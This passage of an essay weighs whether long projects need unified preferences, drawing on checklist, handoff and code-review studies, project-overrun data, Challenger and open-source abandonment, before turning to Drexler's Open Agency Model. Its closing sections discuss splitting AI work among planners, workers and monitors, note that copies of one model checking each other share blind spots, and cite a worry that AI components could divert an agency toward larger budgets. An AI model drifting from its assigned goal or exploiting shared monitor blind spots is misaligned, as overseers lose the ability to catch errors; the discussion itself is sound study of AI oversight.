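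The most direct test would compare firms with similar staff, routines and resources, some under a single owner with settled priorities and others under a divided board. If both kinds finished about the same share of their long projects, unity at the top would not seem necessary. If the firms with a single owner finished a much larger share, it would be hard to attribute their success to structure alone. The comparison would also have to account for project leaders, since a determined one might keep the work going under a divided board.

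## What checklists, handoffs and review do to the error rate

People forget steps and misread drawings even in a firm with one determined owner, and consistent preferences would not stop these mistakes. Rare mistakes add up over a long project, so the argument from human professionals holds only if structure such as checklists, handoffs and review prevents or catches most of them.

### Two hundred steps and one reviewer

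Suppose a project has 200 dependent steps, a worker gets each one wrong 1 percent of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of getting through without an error is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

Now suppose a reviewer checks every step before the next one starts and catches nine errors in ten. An error survives on only one step in a thousand, so the chance of success is

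$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

The worker is no more careful than before, and the reviewer still misses a tenth of what she is looking for.

Much of this gain disappears if the worker and reviewer have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may have learned the same wrong formula. If the reviewer misses half the worker's errors because she shares them, and catches nine in ten of the rest, errors survive on 0.55 percent of steps. The chance of success is then $0.9945^{200}$, or about 33 percent.

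In general, for $n$ steps, an error rate $e$, a share $s$ of errors that the reviewer has in common with the worker, and a catch rate $c$ for the rest, the chance of success is

$$\bigl[1 - e\,(s + (1-s)(1-c))\bigr]^n.$$

Adding reviewers helps only with errors outside their shared blind spots. The table assumes that all reviewers have the same blind spots and that each one independently catches nine in ten of the other errors.

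| Reviewers | No shared errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| One | 82% | 33% |
| Two | 98% | 36% |
| Any number | Up to 100% | Up to 37% |

Finding one reviewer with a different background would be better. If she shared only a fifth of the worker's errors, the chance of success would be 57 percent. Shared errors impose the same limit when AI models vote on an answer or copies of one model check each other.

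The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can recognize an error and that the worker can repair it in time. If she finds a mistake in step 10 only after step 60, he may have to redo 50 steps, with a 40 percent chance of making at least one new error. The rows and columns are useful for comparison, but the 13 percent is not a forecast for a real project, because most real errors don't ruin one.

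### A surgical checklist in 8 hospitals and in 101

Hospitals are a good place to look for these effects because they repeat the same procedures many times and record the harm when something goes wrong. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The surgical team went through it aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient left the operating room.

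Some checklist items remind people of things they might forget, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others make people talk to each other, by having everyone in the room give their name and role and having the surgeon describe the steps that could go wrong.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent, and the share who died in the hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

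There was no comparison group, so something else may have changed at the same time, and staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. The results for individual hospitals make it harder to tell what the checklist did. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent and surgical infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, as you would expect if the checklist worked as a good reminder. At another, staff were already carrying out all six of the tracked safety steps for 94 percent of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The team briefings may have helped there, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how faithfully teams held them.

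Ontario provided a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before adoption with those in the three months after, covering more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

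The Ontario figures are consistent with anything from a 20 percent cut in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so a modest benefit is possible. If the observed drop was real, it amounts to six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations. But a halving of deaths, as in the eight hospitals, is well outside that range.

Differences between the patients may explain part of this. About 60 percent of the Ontario patients had surgery without being admitted, compared with about 10 percent in the earlier study, so there was less harm to prevent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Urbach and colleagues also found no significant drop in deaths among inpatients or emergency cases.

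A group of the checklist's supporters, including people who had helped hospitals across Canada introduce it, objected to the study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. Hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but other critics questioned whether they had really used it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial by the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape that accompanied the study.

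Urbach and colleagues also considered this explanation. Ontario had not required formal team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational program. In one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 percent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for patients in those operations. That comparison is unreliable because teams may be more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is in urgent danger.

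I think a surgical checklist can help, mainly where staff have been skipping important steps, but the original study probably overstated the typical benefit.

### Catheters and the right to stop a doctor

A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors place in a large vein, and it can let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe a program known as Keystone that tried to prevent these infections in intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. It promoted five practices:

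- washing hands
- using full barrier precautions, such as sterile gowns and drapes
- cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoiding the groin as a site where possible
- removing catheters that patients no longer need

The checklist reminding staff of these practices was only a small part of the program. The program also put the supplies together on one cart and asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, an antiseptic that only 19 percent of the hospitals had been including in their catheter kits. A reminder to use it would have been little help if doctors couldn't find any. Each unit had a doctor and a nurse as team leaders and received regular reports of its own infections.

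Staff also had to stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. This makes review effective by getting people to act on the errors they notice, which the simple formula assumes they do. If a nurse sees a senior doctor forget to wash his hands but says nothing, she hasn't caught the error, and her $c$ in the formula is zero. A rule that entitles her to stop him can raise $c$ even if she learns nothing new about infections.

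Among 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The drop in the average overstates the improvement in a typical unit, because a few units started with very high rates and the median starting rate was only 2.7. A statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals estimated a 66 percent reduction. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) reports that the lower rates persisted 18 months after participation.

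Keystone had no randomized comparison either, because all the units wanted to take part and choose their own starting dates. 48 of the 103 units supplied no data from before the program, though the results were similar in the units that reported throughout.

More than 200 intensive care units in England joined *Matching Michigan*, a copy of the Michigan program, in stages between 2009 and 2011. Infections fell to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the Michigan figure. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60 percent drop and large differences in how units detected and reported infections. But Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, found that rates also fell significantly in the comparison group of units that had not yet started, so the drop alone does not show that the program worked.

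These are not good grounds for dismissing the Michigan result. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a later trial that randomly assigned the program to hospitals elsewhere, in which hospitals using it improved faster than the general trend. The paper also points out that England had promoted much the same practices as national policy since 2007. The units waiting to join therefore already had some structure, and the English comparison measured what one more program added.

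### What one doctor tells the next

A long project changes hands many times, and each handoff is a chance to lose information. In hospitals, doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift. A tired doctor may tell her replacement that a child is "doing fine" and forget to mention a blood test due at midnight.

The I-PASS program specifies what a handoff must contain. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. A contingency plan such as "If her temperature goes above 39, repeat the cultures" works like the if-then plans that psychologists have studied, except that one person makes the plan and another carries it out. For the synthesis, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, which adds a second person as a check and lets the first doctor correct misunderstandings before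 leaving.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a test of a handoff program in nine pediatric residency programs. Research nurses looked for errors in the records of 10,740 admissions, drawn from a six-month period before the handoff program began and another after. Two physicians who did not know which period a case came from then classified each suspected error.

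| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The last row shows harm that does not come from a mistake, which better handoffs should not affect. The small change there could easily be chance. If the hospitals had simply been admitting healthier children, that harm would probably have fallen too. Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

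Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Diagnostic errors became less common, while medication errors barely changed. A doctor who learns from a good handoff which drug a patient needs can still enter the wrong dose.

A larger follow-up, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), followed the program's introduction at 32 hospitals, including units for adults. The share of observed spoken handoffs that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 20 to 66 percent. Doctors in training reported 47 percent fewer cases in which a bad handoff harmed a patient.

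This second figure is less reliable than the first trial's. It comes from the doctors' own reports, the response rate was 59 percent, and everyone knew whether the program had started. The researchers chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for the strength of their teams, and outside mentors coached them for about a year and a half. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, though they designed the study before the company was founded, and a separate team analyzed the data.

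If a better handoff cut the worker's error rate by 23 percent, as in the nine-hospital trial, the 200-step project's chance of success without a reviewer would rise only from 13 to 21 percent. Even the 66 percent reduction from Michigan would bring it to just 51 percent. These are rough illustrations, since an infection is not a failed project step, but they suggest that a long project needs several safeguards to be reliable, preferably ones that fail in different ways.

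### Completed forms and unchanged habits

A hospital can adopt a checklist by sending a memo, but getting a surgeon to stop and listen while a nurse reads it out is harder. If the nurse reads it silently and ticks every box, the hospital can report full compliance even though nobody has checked anything.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units in England, 17 of which were taking part in *Matching Michigan*. One of the 17 transformed its practices, five stepped up what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Many staff saw the program as another government order. Some suspected that officials would use their infection figures to shame them, and arguments about how to define an infection stalled training sessions. Keystone's units had met regularly and compared results, but in England few people joined the calls meant to keep units in touch.

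This is a problem for the claim that structure explains reliable work. The same five practices seem to have had a larger effect where staff wanted to take part, so someone who agrees with Soares could say that the checklist only helped people do what they already wanted. A similar objection applies to the Indian textile firms, which had volunteered to work with their consultants.

The Ontario data provide a little evidence on the other side. Urbach and colleagues guessed that hospitals that adopted the checklist early were more enthusiastic about it, but these hospitals did no better than the late adopters. Adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm, though, and if the checklist had little effect anywhere, there was little effect for enthusiasm to increase.

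Checklists, handoffs and review may require only that people care about the task in front of them, or at least do not resent being checked, which is much less than having unified preferences.

### Review on software projects

Placing a catheter takes minutes and a handoff takes less time, so none of these studies shows how review affects errors over weeks or months. Software projects offer closer evidence, because programmers often check each other's changes throughout a project.

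In a 2014 study of three open-source projects, Shane McIntosh and colleagues estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and that components whose changes were reviewed with few people taking part had up to five. This fits the hospital evidence that completing a procedure as a formality is not enough. But it is only a correlation, and teams may neglect to review a component for reasons that also make it worse.

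Reviewers may also catch less than people assume. In a 2013 study of code review at Microsoft, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that developers and managers gave finding defects as their main reason for review, but the reviews were less about defects than expected and did more to spread knowledge of the code and suggest other solutions. Spreading that knowledge can be valuable on a long project, where someone else may have to take over the work, but it is a different benefit from catching nine in ten errors, the rate used in the example.

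An experiment reported by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986 gives direct evidence that separate workers make correlated errors. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without working together, and the researchers ran a million tests on every program. Failures were rare, but several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. This may be because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. A reviewer is in a worse position than these programmers, because she sees the worker's answer first and may find it convincing.

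Many engineering projects also use stage reviews, where a panel decides whether the work is ready for the next phase. These are the closest human equivalent to checking a long plan during the work, but their effect is hard to measure. Each project produces only one result, and firms may review their riskiest projects most closely, which would make review look harmful. The software studies also don't measure how many projects reached their goals, only the number of defects. So the case for review over many weeks rests more on the arithmetic and an analogy with shorter tasks than on direct evidence.

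### Steps that nobody has listed

The hospital procedures have known right answers. Everyone agrees that a surgeon should operate on the correct knee, and the team can check this in seconds. On a long project, no one could have listed some of the most important decisions at the start, and a wrong choice may look sensible for weeks.

A few such decisions can undo much of the benefit of checking everything else. Suppose 190 of the 200 steps are routine, with the same 1 percent error rate and a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten. The other ten are new decisions, which the worker gets wrong 10 percent of the time, and the reviewer recognizes only half of those mistakes. The chance of success is

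$$0.999^{190} \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.50.$$

If a team checked all 190 routine steps perfectly, the project's chance of success would still be only 60 percent. The team should spend its next hour of review on the ten hard decisions, even though a checklist for the routine steps is much easier to write.

Step-by-step review can also miss the kind of failure described in the money pump argument. The engineer who keeps switching between three bracket designs is an example. If his reviewer weighs strength and weight the way he does, she will approve the change from A to C, then from C to B, then from B to A, because each looks like an improvement and no single step is an error. To catch the problem, she would need a record of the earlier switches and a limit on how many to allow.

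Teams can find some hidden errors by testing early. A reviewer may not see from a drawing that a bracket will crack, but a prototype under load can reveal it in week two, when there is still time to choose another design. The test can also catch a mistake that the reviewer and the engineer share, because it does not depend on the reviewer's beliefs about the bracket. But someone still has to choose the right load, and if both of them underestimate the weight the bracket must carry, it will pass the test and fail in use.

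## How often human projects succeed, and whether someone must want them finished

A project can fail even with good checklists and careful reviewers. The second premise of the argument from human professionals is that most long projects reach their stated goal, however late or expensive they are.

### Finished, and finished as promised

The best-known figures seem to refute this. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget and 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time. Only half a percent do both and deliver the expected benefits.

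But these figures measure how often projects met their promised targets, and a project can miss those targets and still get built. The Scottish Parliament building opened despite going 978 percent over budget. The builders of the Sydney Opera House had to dynamite much of their early work and start again, and a scaled-down version opened ten years late. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), every Olympic Games has cost more than planned. The organizers can't postpone the opening, so they have to spend more when problems arise. Montreal held its Games in 1976, but the stadium's promised retractable roof was not in place until 1989.

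The figure for benefits is harder to dismiss. Of the projects that met both budget and schedule, only about one in 17 also delivered the expected benefits. Suppose a city builds a metro line for 100,000 passengers a day and only 60,000 use it. The builders have reached their goal, and working more steadily would not have attracted more passengers. But if a firm orders software to speed up its billing and the staff go back to the old system, the project has failed. Reading "stated goal" generously therefore makes the second premise too easy to defend.

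The size of the overruns depends heavily on the type of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared the final costs of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates when the decision to invest was made. Slightly more than half cost more than estimated. The table shows eight of the 23 project types.

| Project type | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
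|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the pattern by modularity. A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, so a problem with one panel tends not to affect the others. Most nuclear plants are one of a kind, and a change to one part can force changes elsewhere. This is a problem for the second premise, because the long projects at issue have many dependent steps and a plan that people must revise. Costs are least predictable on the projects that best fit that description, although this does not show that people abandon those projects more often.

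*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but a few very large overruns raised the average cost to 1.8 times the estimate. The largest overrun was on a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

Let $X$ be the final cost divided by the estimate. Among projects whose cost at least doubled, the curve that the researchers fitted implies

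$$P(X \ge x \mid X \ge 2) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}.$$

About 41 percent of these projects would cost at least four times the estimate, and about 12 percent at least ten times. The researchers suggest this happens because components depend on each other, so one fault can set off a chain of others. A computer simulation supported this explanation.

A firm that cancels a system budgeted at $10 million after learning that it will cost $100 million may be making the right decision, and its preferences may be consistent. The project still counts as a failure by the definition used here, so a low completion rate does not always mean that people cannot stick to a goal.

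### The projects missing from the data

None of these figures measures how many projects people finish. The IT researchers left out terminated projects, because organizations tend not to keep final figures for them. They also contacted 367 firms and got data from only 29, probably ones that manage their projects better than most.

Suppose 100 projects start and 30 are later abandoned. If 48 percent of the other 70 finish on budget, a database of finished projects will show a 48 percent success rate, although only 34 of the original 100 succeeded. The second premise is about the completion rate, which is 70 percent here and can't be calculated from that database.

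The *planning fallacy* is a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students close to finishing their honors theses when they would submit them. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30 percent finished by the date they thought most likely, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when asked to assume everything would go as badly as possible.

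The averages exclude four students who had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. Of the 37 students, 33 (89 percent) finished, even though the group did badly at keeping its promises.

The students' predicted dates were wrong, but those who predicted a later finish generally did finish later. In another of the paper's experiments, the bias disappeared when people connected their predictions to their past experience. The planning fallacy therefore seems to be a mistake about how long work takes, which someone with consistent preferences could make. Buehler and colleagues add that promoters of big public schemes may deliberately underestimate costs to win approval. A missed date or budget is therefore often better evidence about the original estimate than about the work.

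### Half-built schools in Ghana

Few researchers have counted unfinished projects on a large scale. In *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, Williams (2016) examined more than 14,000 small projects, such as schools and latrines, that were started in Ghana between 2011 and 2013, mostly by local governments. About a third were never finished, and these used up nearly a fifth of local governments' capital spending. In a shorter memo, Williams (2016) reports that the average project should have taken five months, but only 46 percent were complete after a year. After three years, 35.5 percent were still unfinished.

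About two thirds of these projects succeeded, even though the buildings were simple and local politicians badly wanted results to show voters. If this rate were typical, the word "reliably" in the second premise would be hard to defend. It probably isn't typical of engineering firms in rich countries, but databases that leave out abandoned projects can't show how much better those firms do.

Williams considered three explanations for unfinished buildings: officials stole the money, politicians left the work undone so that voters would reelect them to complete it, or local politicians could not keep their bargains with each other from one year to the next. The evidence supported the third.

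For example, suppose four villages in a district, A, B, C and D, each want a school. Each school takes two payments, the district can afford two payments a year, and a different alliance of villages controls the budget each year.

| Year | No rule | Rule: finish before starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start A and B | Start A and B |
| 2 | Finish B, start C | Finish A and B |
| 3 | Finish C, start D | Build all of C |

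With the rule, the district gets three schools for the same money that would otherwise build two schools and half of two more. Each village wants the same thing throughout, but the district's choices change with the alliance in charge.

In Ghana, two funds paid for projects in the same districts, under the same politicians and officials. The central government's fund let districts choose whether to finish existing projects or start new ones. Under the other fund, financed mainly by foreign donors, a district could lose future payments if it did not budget to finish its existing projects first. Districts completed significantly more of the donor-funded projects, even when Williams compared projects of the same type with the same contractor. The gap was largest where party and ethnic divisions made bargains hard to keep, and it disappeared in districts without those divisions.

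This is the closest evidence so far to a direct test of the third premise, that competence and structure, rather than a hidden unity, explain why projects get finished. Divided districts left more work unfinished when they were free to choose, as a follower of Soares would expect. But a funding rule offset much of this without changing what any village wanted. Where the politicians already agreed, the rule seems to have made little difference.

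Officials can apply such a rule without caring about any particular school, as long as they check the budget. But the rule needs few exceptions because finishing a half-built school is nearly always sensible. A rule that forced a firm to finish every half-built reactor would do more harm.

### Following procedure at NASA

A funding rule can keep work going without showing whether the work still serves its purpose. An organization can follow good procedures for years even as its work serves that purpose less and less.

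The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold weather could weaken the seals. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

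The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger disaster because she expected to find managers who had broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had followed it consistently. Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings in flight, so they examined the boosters afterwards, fixed what had gone wrong and flew again. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to accept the O-ring problem as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from a standard the *normalization of deviance*.

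A standard can slip even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose a review panel approves a launch if the expected damage is at most 10 percent worse than on the last safe flight. After eight flights, the panel could be accepting more than twice the original damage, since $1.1^8 \approx 2.1$. This can happen because the panel compares each flight only with the one before, and a fixed limit set at the first flight would prevent it.

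Unified preferences might not have saved the Challenger crew. Everyone involved wanted the astronauts to come home, but they disagreed about how dangerous the cold was. PSNet (2005), a patient safety site, notes that Vaughan identified two causes besides schedule pressure: knowledge was scattered among groups that didn't share it, and staff explained away unwelcome test results. If NASA had been more single-minded about its launch schedule, it might have listened to the engineers even less.

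The *Challenger* accident shows that structure can fail even when people follow it. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, and another seven people died. In the preface to the new edition of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) describes the decisions behind the two accidents as similar. Besides procedures, an organization needs someone with the standing to ask whether the original goal is still safe, and managers who will act on the answer.

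### Employees who want to please their bosses

If someone has to keep the goal in view, an organization may still need unified preferences, and its structure may only change who holds them. A commenter under Soares's post made this objection to the example of corporations whose employees have no long-run goals. The commenter described a corporation as largely a tree of supervisors, in which employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs, and strong incentives keep these wants aligned, although people also push back.

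The person who gave the corporation example agreed that employees want things but doubted that those wants had to be long-term. This person added that how far ahead the wants extend matters a lot for the danger from AI.

In a hypothetical two-year project to build a pump, the draftsman wants his supervisor to approve Friday's drawing, the supervisor wants a good quarterly report, and the director above her wants a larger budget in the fall. Only the owner wants a pump on sale in two years. If the owner decides to make compressors instead, the draftsman can draw one for the same approval, so what he wants helps produce whichever machine the owner chooses.

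The objection is therefore right that people throughout a firm want things. But this doesn't mean that one ranking governs everyone's choices, or even that most employees care about the pump. The owner still has to want the pump for long enough to keep setting the right targets.

A chain of people with short-run wants also works only if each boss can judge the work of those below. The forum post *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* discusses the claim that only the top and bottom of a hierarchy are in touch with reality, while everyone in between tries to look good to a direct supervisor. If the draftsman's supervisor can't tell a sound drawing from a neat one, the draftsman will learn to make neat ones. The post has no measurements, but its argument fits the managers at Morton Thiokol, who gave in to pressure from NASA, fairly well.

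A project can also succeed when different people pursue its aim at different times. In 1871, British Columbia joined Canada on the condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881, but a depression and political changes delayed completion until 1885. Canada could finish the line without any one leader wanting it for all 14 years, because British Columbia could insist on the agreement. One successful railway is weak evidence, though, since people remember finished railways better than canceled ones.

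### A strong manager for each car

Car development provides some evidence on whether one committed person makes a difference. Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987) compared 29 new-car projects in Japan, the United States and Europe, and sorted them by how the firm coordinated the work.

- In a *functional structure*, there was no project manager, and departments such as body engineering coordinated through the ordinary hierarchy and its rules.
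- A *lightweight project manager* coordinated the work but had little influence over the design and relatively low status.
- A *heavyweight project manager* was responsible for every aspect of the car, championed its concept, worked directly with the engineers and ranked about as high as the head of a major department.

| Structure | Average time to develop the car | Engineering hours, compared with functional projects |
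|---|---|---|
| Functional | 66 months | 100% |
| Lightweight manager | 53 months | 65% |
| Heavyweight manager | 46 months | 34% |

These averages are not adjusted for differences between the cars or the firms. Only four projects had a heavyweight manager, and most of those were Japanese, while no Japanese project had a functional structure. Japanese firms also relied more on capable suppliers, which saved time. When Clark and colleagues adjusted for the type of car and whether the firm was Japanese, the difference in development time was no longer statistically significant. The saving in engineering hours shrank but remained large.

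Clark and Fujimoto went further in a 1991 book. According to *From Manufacturing to Design* (2007), they found that the best-coordinated projects had a heavyweight manager who stayed committed from beginning to end, and they considered such managers necessary for success in the car industry. *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that American and European firms later narrowed the gap with Japan, partly by strengthening project management. The firms also changed how they worked with suppliers and overlapped more stages of development, so it is hard to say how much the managers contributed.

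The 1987 study supports a weaker claim. A strong manager seems to reduce the work a project takes, and perhaps the time, without being strictly necessary. Six of the 29 projects had no project manager, and those firms still developed their cars, though more slowly and with far more work. The study did not examine how many car projects firms abandoned, and a determined manager might matter most in preventing that.

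A heavyweight manager has to keep one car's concept steady for about four years. She has to be consistent within the project to do this, but she doesn't need unified preferences. If she left halfway through, a successor with quite different tastes could take over the same concept.

Leaders can also get workers to share the aim. Flyvbjerg and Gardner credit the success of Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow Airport mainly to its team. The project's leaders wrote contracts that gave companies no reason to blame each other, listened to the workforce and told everyone that the project came before any client or contractor. It finished on budget and on time. Structure helped create a shared purpose, so structure and purpose are not really rival explanations. But this is a single case, from writers looking for lessons in successes, and the shared purpose was limited to building one terminal.

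### Software that loses all its core developers

A stricter test of whether a project's aim depends on the people pursuing it is to see what happens when they all leave. Such departures are common in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and volunteers do much of the work.

A project's *truck factor* developers are the smallest group whose departure would put it in serious trouble. The name comes from the idea of a truck hitting them. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) identified these developers as the main contributors to at least half of a project's files. They counted a developer as gone after a year without contributions.

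Of 1,932 popular projects, 315 had lost all their core developers. New core developers took over 128 of these, or 41 percent. In one project, composer/satis, both core developers stopped contributing in 2015, and a newcomer had become a core developer by January 2017. So a project doesn't have to depend on the same people, or on any preference that only they had.

Yet most of the 315 projects did not recover, and 86 percent of those that did relied on one new core developer. In a survey by Avelino and colleagues, people who had taken over a project said their main reason was that they used the software themselves. The files preserved the earlier work, but someone had to want the program enough to continue it.

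Survival is less common among ordinary projects. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many smaller ones. About 90 percent had lost their whole core team, often just one person, at least once, and only 27 percent of those attracted a new core developer. Older projects with more contributors were more likely to survive.

These rates are a poor guide to what happens in firms. An open-source project usually has no owner who will hire a replacement, and some projects may stop because the software already does what people need. Firms routinely replace staff, and a new engineer will work on a half-designed pump for the salary. But the volunteer projects show that when nobody is paid to continue, the written record can make it possible to resume the work later, but whether that happens depends on someone new wanting to do it.

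### Korsgaard and Rovane on unified agents

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard would start the search for unity earlier, with what it takes to act at all. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (1999) argues that people make themselves into unified agents by deliberating and choosing. If a craving overpowers a person's other impulses, the resulting behavior comes from a force inside her rather than from her. For it to be her action, she must choose it in a way that unites her, much as a crowd of people needs a constitution to act as a city.

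Korsgaard argues against *particularistic willing*, which means choosing something for this occasion only, with no commitment about similar occasions. She thinks someone who always chose this way would have nothing to distinguish herself from whatever impulse was moving her. Korsgaard uses this argument as a step in deriving the authority of Kant's basic moral principle from the idea of reflective action. Garnett (2011) questions the step in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*.

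Even if Korsgaard is right, someone can have the kind of unity she describes without having unified preferences. The engineer who settles on bracket B and sticks to it acts on a principle he endorses, even though his preferences are still cyclic. The golfers who putt differently for par and birdie are also acting, so the unity that action requires must allow inconsistencies like theirs.

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that people have reason to unify their thoughts and choices when they are committed to a project that requires it. On her view, the human body does not determine how many agents it contains. Several people can therefore form one agent around a joint project, and a single human being could contain more than one agent if different parts of her life had separate commitments.

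On Rovane's account, a team building a hospital might be one agent in that work, even while its members disagree about almost everything else. A defender of unified preferences could then say that the team succeeded because it was a unified agent. But this unity covers only what the project requires, and it can end when the hospital opens. The account is also a philosophical claim about what agents are, so it isn't evidence about how often real teams achieve this unity, or how much of it comes from contracts and supervision.

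### The second and third premises, revised

The second premise needs weaker wording. Professionals and firms often finish long projects, but they rarely finish them as promised, and nobody knows the overall completion rate. In the best count of started projects cited here, from Ghana, about two thirds of simple buildings were finished. For a better estimate, researchers would need to register projects at the start and follow every one, including those that are abandoned, merged into others or forgotten.

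The third premise should add that competence and structure can get a project finished if something also keeps its goal fixed throughout. In a car company, that can be a strong manager, and in a Ghanaian district it was partly a funding rule. On an open-source project, it may be a stranger who needs the software. This role can change hands halfway through or be shared by several people, but projects that nobody keeps on course tend to stop or, as at NASA, drift from their goal.

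Soares is right that long projects need persistence. The human evidence suggests that this persistence must take the form of consistency about the project itself. There is no sign that the people or arrangements keeping the project going must also have one consistent ranking of everything else.

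## Experiments with AI agents organized like a firm

The fourth premise of the argument from human professionals is that AI agents can have the same competence and structure as people. Researchers and companies have begun testing the claim about structure by giving AI agents managers, reviewers, task lists and notes from the previous shift. Most of these experiments are far shorter than a human project, and some come from companies that sell AI agents.

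### Drexler's division of labor

In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed organizing AI the way institutions organize people. Institutions that build factories or develop drugs divide the planning, deciding, working and auditing among different people rather than letting one person do it all in private, and Drexler thinks AI should divide important tasks the same way.

Suppose a city wants a water treatment plant. Several models draft plans from a prompt that states the goal. Other models criticize and compare the drafts to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out parts of the plan, each with its own budget and schedule, while others monitor the results and help people revise the plan.

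The goal is part of the prompt, as in Christiano's reply to Soares, so the city can switch to building a bridge by changing the prompt. Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles, not ability, and that one very capable model could fill every role. The proposal gives up only having a single process hold the goal, make the plan and act on it.

Commenters doubted that such an agency would be fast or cheap enough. One defender guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware, but thought companies would pay for that to avoid ruinous mistakes. A critic worried that even well-behaved parts could divert the agency from its purpose, for example because each one benefits from a larger budget, a problem also familiar to managers of human departments.

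Parts combined in this way may also work less well than parts developed together. A single agent remembers why it made each choice, while a planner has to put everything the builder needs into a message. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents preparing figures for the same report. One assumes the company's fiscal year ends in December, and the other assumes March. Neither sees the other's work, and the agent that combines their figures doesn't know their assumptions differ.

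Drexler argues that merging all the roles would have serious drawbacks and wouldn't really make things simpler. He offers no measurements, but later experiments provide some.

### A million moves without a mistake

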